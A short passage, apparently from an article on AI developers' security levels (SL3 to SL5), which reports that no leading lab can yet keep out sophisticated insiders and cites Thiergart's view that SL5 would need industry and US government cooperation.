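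The estimate is a year and a half old, and companies may have improved since then. But Anthropic reportedly admitted in August 2026 that no leading developer can yet keep out sophisticated insiders, which suggests that none has fully reached SL3, the level at which a system should withstand such insiders. Thiergart thought that companies could reach SL4 without coordinating across the industry and with government, but that SL5 would need AI developers, large cloud providers and the US government to work together.
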